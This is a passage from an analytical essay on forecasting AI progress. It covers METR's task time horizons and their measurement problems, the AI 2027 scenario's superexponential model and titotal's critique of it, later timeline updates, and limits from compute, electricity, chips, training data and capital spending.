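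The November update makes this harder to judge. Its figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median and far below 100. The figure rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, little more than one doubling in nine and a half months, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about 75. The most likely explanation is that the two figures are on different scales, since the old tasks could barely measure Opus 4.6 and METR then replaced them with harder ones. If so, the figures aren't evidence that progress slowed or that the January forecast was too low. To show a bend in the curve, a critic would need to compare models that METR tested on the same tasks.

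Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for very long tasks. Several people can't share a small bug fix, because each step depends on the last, but a team may finish a month-long project sooner by dividing it up. If most long projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks or less, an AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But it might work for a surprising amount of software.

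METR's rules already exclude the obvious cases. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. That rule is harder to apply to a large piece of software, which a team can only partly divide.

### Uncertain human times

The human completion times for long tasks are mostly educated guesses. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Paying professionals to spend days on a task is expensive, and many of those hired fail.

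This affects the horizons more than the doubling time. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the number of months between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the doubling time. Suppose the estimates for one-hour tasks are right, but those for 16-hour tasks are double the true values. Then what looks like four doublings is really three, and a doubling time of 3.6 months should be 4.8.

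The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating human completion times as uncertain instead of fixed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

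### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. If that is wrong, equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal amounts of progress, even if the timings are perfect. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and allowed any relationship between difficulty and human time in which longer tasks were never easier.

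The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction matters most for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian say they aren't challenging the exponential growth itself.

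Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than the pair's own corrected horizons did. By drawing a straight line through the flat stretch, METR may have been charting general ability on its tasks instead of time. This supports the trend as a record of progress on those tasks, but makes the hours and minutes on the chart harder to take literally.

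Nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the set. If each doubling of length there added twice as much difficulty, an AI system improving at a steady pace would need 7.2 months to double its horizon instead of 3.6. The chart would bend as critics expect, even though AI progress had not slowed. If difficulty instead stayed flat over another range of lengths, the chart would show a sudden leap.

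### Work that needs judgment

All of these horizons come from tasks that a program can score. Developers can train models very effectively on such tasks, because a computer can generate attempts, check the answers and reward the correct ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the measured acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up similarly.

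METR has found similar exponential trends in other areas, but the time horizons vary widely, and it expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In video understanding, according to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found little correlation between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds, so a time horizon there means very little. Even in programming, METR found that AI did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when an automatic test scored it.

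For its November update, METR tested models on some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades are too few to tell an exponential from an S-curve, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

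Evidence from inside companies gives a similar impression. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style projections with internal data from OpenAI and Google and finds much shorter horizons on real research.

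These results matter for an intelligence explosion because research requires judgment in choosing what to work on and recognizing a useful result. A critic can accept every point on METR's chart and still doubt that the growth extends to such work, without claiming that it follows an S-curve.

### How the choice of measure determines the shape

A percentage score on a fixed test can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't go above 100%. As Ge and colleagues explain, this was one reason METR introduced the time horizon, which has no upper limit. The same progress can follow an exponential when measured by time horizon and an S-curve when measured by test score.

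METR's own formula shows this exactly. Suppose the horizon grows exponentially, so that h = h₀e^(kd), where d is the date and k is the growth rate. Putting this into the formula for success on a task of length t gives

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h₀)^β × e^(−βkd)).

This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Its inflection point comes when the horizon equals the length of the task.

On eight-hour tasks, with β equal to 1, an AI with a one-hour horizon has an 11% chance of success. As the horizon doubles repeatedly, that chance rises to 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The gain per doubling grows to 17 percentage points, then shrinks to five. Someone following only this score might well report that AI was running into a limit, although the horizon had grown at the same rate throughout.

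So a flattening test score is no evidence that AI progress is slowing, because scores on almost any fixed test will flatten if AI keeps improving. An exponential time horizon doesn't prove much about general ability either, since any steadily rising series looks exponential on a suitable scale. Hours of skilled work matter to employers, which is a better reason to use METR's scale than the straight line it produces.

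Although the time horizon has no upper limit, any given set of tasks can only measure it up to a point. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. If METR had kept those tasks, later models would have passed nearly all of them, and it couldn't have told whether their horizons were still growing.

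An infinite time horizon is also less remarkable than it sounds, because it requires only that the chance of success never drops below 50%, however long the task is. If an AI system has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, a one-hour horizon means that chance is 50%, a 27-hour horizon means it is about 2.5%, and a 1,000-hour horizon means it is about 0.07%. If the system always noticed and repaired its mistakes, the chance of a fatal one would be zero and the horizon would be infinite.

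This also explains how a small improvement can look enormous. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues showing that shrinking gains in accuracy on each step can still produce exponential growth in the length of the tasks a model completes. A hyperbolic trend in time horizons would be less absurd than von Foerster's hyperbola for population, since an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task, not an infinite amount of anything.

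Computers have been that reliable at arithmetic for a long time. In the 19th century William Shanks spent many years calculating pi by hand to 707 decimal places, and only the first 527 were right. A laptop can calculate all 707 correctly in less than a second, so its time horizon on that kind of task is measured in years.

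## AI 2027 and its assumption of ever-shorter doublings

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that can do all of its programmers' work, and AI becomes superintelligent before the year is out. The authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, and Alexander later wrote the essay against premature S-curves. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks.

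In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that people have accused it of relying too much on straight lines on graphs. A straight line on METR's chart represents exponential growth because the chart's scale is logarithmic. The line in AI 2027 bends upward, so the scenario assumes even faster growth than the exponential trend that critics already distrust.

The scenario's authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for an AI that could replace programmers, but it was not their central estimate. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

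### How the doublings shrink

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, set out the model behind the date. It estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. The simpler of their two methods has five steps:

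1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80% reliability.
2. Guess the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks.
3. Assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024.
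4. Decide how long later doublings take. Lifland gave a 45% chance that they all take the same time, 45% that each takes 10% less than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.
5. Add a few months for making the AI fast and cheap, subtract about one because companies have better models than the public does, and shorten the whole period to allow for AI's help with research.

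Because of the last step, even the runs that Lifland and Jurkovic called exponential speed up over time.

In the written model and its code, each doubling gets 10% easier, but a chart in the scenario used a figure of 15%. The chart didn't come from the model, and a programming error meant that its curve didn't follow the 15% rule. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the chart's code applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of the horizon itself. The resulting curve rises extremely fast but is finite at every date.

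The model's own curve does reach infinity. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less, all the doublings together take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D.

If the first doubling time, D, is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. Each doubling takes a tenth of the time then remaining, compared with about half in von Foerster's population formula.

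The table shows how the result depends on the 10% and the starting horizon. Its figures are based on a first doubling that takes 4.5 months and a work year of 2,000 hours, and they leave out step 5.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months from 15 minutes to ten years | Months from 15 nanoseconds to ten years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 73 | 234 | Never |
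| 5% | 51 | 84 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 | 30 |

In the 10% row, starting from a horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the ten-year horizon by only eight months. On the plain exponential, the same change delays it by more than 13 years. Changing the shrinkage from 10% to zero has a far larger effect, adding three years. Yet Lifland and Jurkovic used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, while they gave most of their other inputs a range.

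### The reasons for expecting a bend

Lifland and Jurkovic pointed to METR's shorter doubling time since 2024, but acknowledged that it came from few data points. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Someone who can plan a month's work, notice mistakes and recover from them already has most of the skills needed for a two-month project.

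The December 2025 reply relies more on an argument that METR had also made. If an AI is better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate should never fall below 80%, which makes its horizon infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if companies can build such an AI with finite resources, growth must at some point be faster than exponential.

This argument holds if one accepts its premises, but it doesn't show when the bend would come or why the figure should be 10%. The horizon could grow exponentially almost to the end and then shoot up, which the AI Futures Project considers conceivable but unlikely. A reader of the project's blog also objected that a superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than one person could manage in a lifetime. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours, fewer than twelve doublings from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026. At 3.6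 months per doubling, ordinary exponential growth would reach 80,000 hours in about three and a half years.

There is some evidence that doublings are already getting shorter for software tasks with easily checked results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that these tasks are well into the superexponential stage, because an AI can keep finding and fixing its mistakes until the program works. On many other tasks, poor judgment still holds AI systems back.

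### titotal's critique and the reply

The most detailed criticism came from titotal (2025), the pseudonym of a computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The first objection was that Lifland and Jurkovic had not shown why their superexponential curve, which must reach infinity within a few years, was better than the many other possible superexponential curves.

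titotal showed how much this choice matters by fitting two curves to METR's 11 data points. In the first, each doubling was 8.4% shorter than the last. The second was also superexponential but never became infinite. Both had three adjustable parameters and fitted the data about equally well, but for 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. With six curves, some fitted without the earlier data points, titotal got dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

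In its reply, the AI Futures Project agrees with this demonstration. It also answers the point about nanoseconds, which titotal raised as a sign of a problem with the curve. The AI Futures Project ties the length of a doubling to how capable the AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under the 10% rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling, and an infinite horizon would be more than 160 years away. I think this answer succeeds, though it makes the forecast depend even more on choosing the right shrinkage.

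Another objection was that the model fitted the past badly. When run backward, it implied that help from AI had made AI progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic put AI's effect on algorithmic progress at 3 to 30%. A bug caused the mismatch. Lifland had assumed that AI was multiplying the speed of software research by about 1.1 and would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. He meant the gain over working without AI to grow by a steady percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway through. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow by a steady percentage, which gives 3.06.

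Fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months. With other corrections, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The corrected superexponential curve also fitted the older data much better, but the AI Futures Project admits this was partly luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication.

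The two sides also argued about an S-curve. Lifland and Jurkovic's other method fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out barely above the best score so far. Lifland replied that a ceiling of 0.5 made no sense when METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0. He was right, but only because he had information from outside the trend. In any case, the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves rather than the fitted curve, and the group later dropped this part of the model.

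The AI Futures Project still defends superexponential growth, and now thinks it should have given it a probability above 45%. But Lifland's own intuitions don't fit a rule that shortens each doubling by a constant percentage. Without looking at what his answers would imply, he estimated how much harder it is to go from one hour to four, from one week to four, and from one year to four. His answers implied that each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% shorter between weeks and years. He kept the constant rule because he couldn't find an equally simple curve that fitted better, and chose 8% as his median for the next model.

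### How the forecast has fared

That model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, came out at the end of 2025. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder.

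The dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the medians as of August as November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for Brendan Halstead.

The group has also checked the scenario against events. In its first audit, progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, and that AI was speeding up research by only 17% of the predicted amount. By the August audit, the overall pace was 70 to 90% of the prediction. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario also predicted that China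 would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened as far as the AI Futures Project knows.

The August update moved away from time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and partly because people disagree widely about how superexponential the trend is. The authors now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo guessed that AI doubled their speed, that the gain over unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. This plain exponential puts the date only six months later than Kokotajlo's overall median.

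The forecast changed sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate to calculate that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. That put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the chance of this had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

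All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This means an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was 2030. Forecasts that move this much on one new report are still very uncertain, whichever direction they move.

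### Whether the record supports the curve

The results so far fit a plain exponential about as well as they fit the shrinking doublings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour at 50% reliability. Doubling every 4.5 months from then gives about 25 hours by November 2026, while making each doubling 10% shorter gives about 62 hours, even before any speed-up from AI research. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours.

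This comparison only weakly favors the plain exponential, partly because the result depends on the start date. The model starts in April 2025, and from that date the exponential gives about 20 hours and the curve with ever-shorter doublings gives about 43. METR's figure falls between them. METR has also changed its tasks since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

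The doubling times are also inconclusive. Under the 10% rule, a doubling should by now take less than three months. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months, which is shorter than the 4.5 months the model started from but longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January for models released since 2024. If doublings were steadily shrinking, the newer estimate should be shorter, though the change of tasks may again explain why it isn't.

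Lifland and Jurkovic had two separate reasons to expect growth to speed up. One was that longer horizons get easier to double, which is why the model shortens each doubling by 10%. The other was that AI helps with research, so the same progress takes less time. The strongest evidence of acceleration, the speed-up at Anthropic, concerns the second reason. If progress ran at twice the normal speed, METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days would fall to 98 days, or 3.2 months, without the 10% shrinkage. AI's help with research can't fully explain the faster trend, though, because that trend began in 2024, when AI was contributing much less to research.

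AI 2027 was therefore right to expect very fast progress, and critics who expected an early plateau were wrong. But neither result confirms that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A better test should be possible within a year. From the same starting point in February 2025, the plain exponential gives a horizon of about 160 hours in November 2027, while the shrinking doublings give about 6,000 hours, or three years of work. METR would need much longer tasks to distinguish the two forecasts, since its longest current tasks take people about 30 hours.

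## Computing power, electricity and money for AI training

The amount of computation used to train a leading language model, usually called compute, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. METR's time horizons and the AI 2027 scenario both depend heavily on that growth. Of all AI trends, this one has the end that is easiest to calculate, because compute requires chips, electricity and money, and there are records of all three. At present rates, compute will reach most of the limits on these resources in two to four years.

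### How fast each input is growing

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the power figure comes from its *AI energy use*. The last two financial rows cover Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a leading language model | 5× | 5 months |
| Cost of training it | 3.5× | 7 months |
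| Compute in the largest single data center | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest single data center | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months |
| Five companies' capital spending | 1.7× | 16 months |
| The same companies' cash flow from operations | 1.23× | 40 months |

Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chips improve 1.49-fold a year, which together account for the 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute. If companies stopped raising their spending on training, compute would grow only through better chips, and would take four years to grow as much as it now grows in one.

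The fivefold figure is less certain for recent models because most companies no longer publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. In mid-2026, the largest training run it knew of was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply of chips has grown, by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled. If the two companies started at 20% and both grew at OpenAI's rate, while the world total kept tripling, they would have all of it by mid-2031. But chip sales are now growing only 2.5-fold a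 year, and if growth in the world total slows to that rate, they would have all of it by mid-2029.

Growth in the supply of AI computing power has already slowed once, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI's figures for newly sold chips. Yet time horizons, the length of tasks that AI models can complete, began doubling faster at around the same time. The leading companies were taking more of the supply and using it more effectively, by training models to reason.

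### Why steady progress has needed exponential inputs

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a language model's error from the resources that went into it, where error means how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

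Here N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The other two terms are avoidable error, which shrinks as the network and the text grow.

A 2024 re-analysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI corrected the fit and put α at 0.35 and β at 0.37. With those values, and compute divided sensibly between a bigger network and more text, the avoidable error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.18. Using ten times the compute removes about a third of that error, and each halving requires about 49 times as much compute.

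Cutting avoidable error by a given percentage therefore always multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, but each equal absolute cut requires a larger factor than the last. Going from an avoidable error of 0.4 to 0.3 takes 5 times the compute, from 0.3 to 0.2 takes 10 times, and from 0.2 to 0.1 takes 49 times. If compute grows fivefold a year, halving the avoidable error takes about two and a half years, whereas it would take nearly ten if the growth came only from better chips.

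Critics can fairly say that this exponential growth is in the inputs and not in the results. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) writes in a heading that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Epoch AI's index of AI capability fits this description, since it has risen by a steady 14 points a year while compute multiplied. However, prediction error and index points are no more natural as scales than hours of work, and a small fall in error has sometimes separated a model that could write working programs from one that couldn't.

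Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute each year. Combined with the fivefold annual growth in actual compute, it means that "effective compute" grows 14-fold a year.

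The two factors aren't independent, though. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's estimate implies for those eleven years. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of compute. Part of the apparent gain from better algorithms therefore depended on having more chips, and would have been much smaller without them. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, so it's unclear whether they could keep improving AI with a fixed supply of chips.

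### Electricity

In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, the best-known attempt to calculate the limits. They compared power, chips, data and the delays in moving signals between chips, and found that power was the tightest constraint. The available power would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by 2030, roughly 400 times as many as Grok 4 used. If training runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4, they will reach that level in early 2029.

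The report forecast single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the first site passed one gigawatt in 2026. A later Epoch AI projection, which Human Progress quotes, put the power needs of the largest AI supercomputer at 9 gigawatts in 2030. Power capacity at the largest site has since doubled every ten months instead of every year, and at that rate it would reach 9 gigawatts in late 2028.

AI data centers worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, power demand grows about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, it would match the average electricity consumption of the United States, about 480 gigawatts, in autumn 2030. A McKinsey projection cited by The Information puts data center demand at only 156 gigawatts by 2030, but AI alone would pass that level in late 2028 if the present trend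 continued.

Power still limits AI training less than these figures suggest, because electricity is a small part of the cost. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A company that has spent $38 billion will pay double for power rather than wait. xAI got its first 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines on trailers.

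Known construction plans fall short of the trend. The record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI's fitted trend line reaches the equivalent of roughly five million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. The largest site on its list for that date, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million. Since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, a larger one would probably need to be under construction already. However, the list doesn't cover every site, and companies can fill buildings with newer chips than they planned.

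### Chips and memory

Sevilla and colleagues thought factories could supply enough chips for a training run about 4.5 times larger than power would allow. At the present rate of growth, training runs would reach that size in early 2030. Their estimates of the chips available for training ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents. They expected packaging the chips and making high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, to cause more difficulty than printing the chips.

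They seem to have been right about memory. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) describes it as becoming a binding constraint, with Samsung and SK Hynix making about 70% of the world's DRAM, the broader category that includes this memory. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% two years later. Shortages normally raise prices, and higher prices also pay for new factories, so this limit may ease for a while once they open.

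Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip supply has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between Nvidia's chip generations. Other suppliers were still growing very fast, and the compute in Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### Text to learn from

Under the scaling law, the best amount of training text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so five times the compute calls for about 2.2 times the text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the useful stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments). Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If text use grew 2.2-fold a year from there, it would reach the whole stock around the start of 2028.

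This group's 2022 forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026 did badly. In 2024 the group moved the likely date to 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032, partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as useful as books, and partly because developers could reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on fresh text.

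Developers also depend less on human writing than they once did. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, produces new training material with each attempt. It works best on tasks whose results a computer can check, so the shortage of human examples may matter more for work that needs judgment.

### Money

American technology companies pay for most of the world's AI data centers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $840 billion, or 2.5% of American output, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress puts at an annual rate of $33.0 trillion in the same quarter.

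Output was growing at 6.2% a year before adjusting for inflation, by the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If spending grows 70% a year, its share of output is multiplied each year by 1.70/1.062, or 1.60. The number of years until it reaches a share s is

years = ln(s / 2.5%) / ln(1.60).

For 10% of output, this gives 2.9 years, or the middle of 2029. The table also shows the results for growth rates of 84%, the rate over the past year, and 14%, the rate implied by the analysts' estimates that FactSet (2026) reported in July. Those estimates rise from $690 billion in 2026 to $900 billion in 2028.

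| Share of US output | Years at 84% growth | Years at 70% growth | Years at 14% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 19 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 4.4 | 29 |
| 100% | 6.7 | 7.8 | 52 |

Railway building took about 7% of Britain's national income at its peak in 1847 and then collapsed. If AI spending grew 70% a year, it would pass that share in late 2028. All business investment in the United States is only about 14% of output.

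US output is only a yardstick here, because the companies also build abroad and not all of the spending is for AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* counts only investment inside the United States in data centers, hardware and networking, and gets 1.4% of output for the first quarter of 2026. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) counts the total spending of five companies and gets about 2% for the same quarter. Because growth is so fast, starting from 1.4% delays the 10% date by only about nine months.

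Analysts have underestimated AI spending before. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. The estimates for 2028 resemble the IEA's solar projections in that they show growth dropping from over 80% to 14% almost at once. Fitzgerald already thinks spending is likely to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

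This time there is a visible reason for a slowdown. In June, Epoch AI extrapolated that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it has. The extrapolation was right about the total, but Alphabet's spending overtook its cash flow two quarters early and Meta's about a year early. A fine and some inventory purchases made Alphabet's quarter look worse. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day.

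AI companies can borrow to keep expanding their computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of loans for Anthropic's data centers and chips, part of a plan Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors lent $4.5 billion of this at 8.5% interest with no guarantee from a larger company. They lent another $24 billion at 5.75% because they would be repaid first and Broadcom had promised to cover losses. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

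That is convincing for tens of billions of dollars, but less so for trillions. The loans depend on guarantees from suppliers such as Google, which backs the rent on the data centers. Google's parent company now has negative free cash flow and $924 billion of purchase commitments of its own.

Demand, which ended the iPod's growth, isn't yet limiting AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If customers keep paying, revenue can replace some of the borrowing, but it would have to reach trillions of dollars within a few years to keep pace. Epoch AI thinks this would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

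### What slower growth in compute would do to AI

Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would keep buying better chips every year and adding them to the old ones. If the stock of chips had just tripled in a year and none wore out, it would still double in the first year of flat spending and grow by about 74% in the second. Growth would fall toward 49% a year over several years.

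Flat spending would eventually have a large effect on AI capability, however. Suppose time horizons follow effective compute. If better methods keep multiplying effective compute by 2.8 a year while physical compute grows only 1.49-fold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year instead of 14-fold, and time horizons double about every 6.6 months instead of every 3.6. If progress in methods depends so closely on compute that it slows in proportion, the doubling time becomes 14.5 months. Growth would still be exponential in both cases, so on a logarithmic chart the line for time horizons would become less steep but keep rising.

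*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, estimates how much slower growth in computing power could delay AI progress. Time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, as did training compute. The paper's model implies that the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. The authors apply it to OpenAI's own projections, in which the company's compute grows more slowly in later years. In one case, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend would suggest. The model assumes that AI research can't speed itself up without more chips, so it can't be used as evidence against that possibility.

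The proportion between growth in time horizons and growth in compute has also not held since 2024. Time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as before, but the growth rate of compute hasn't doubled.

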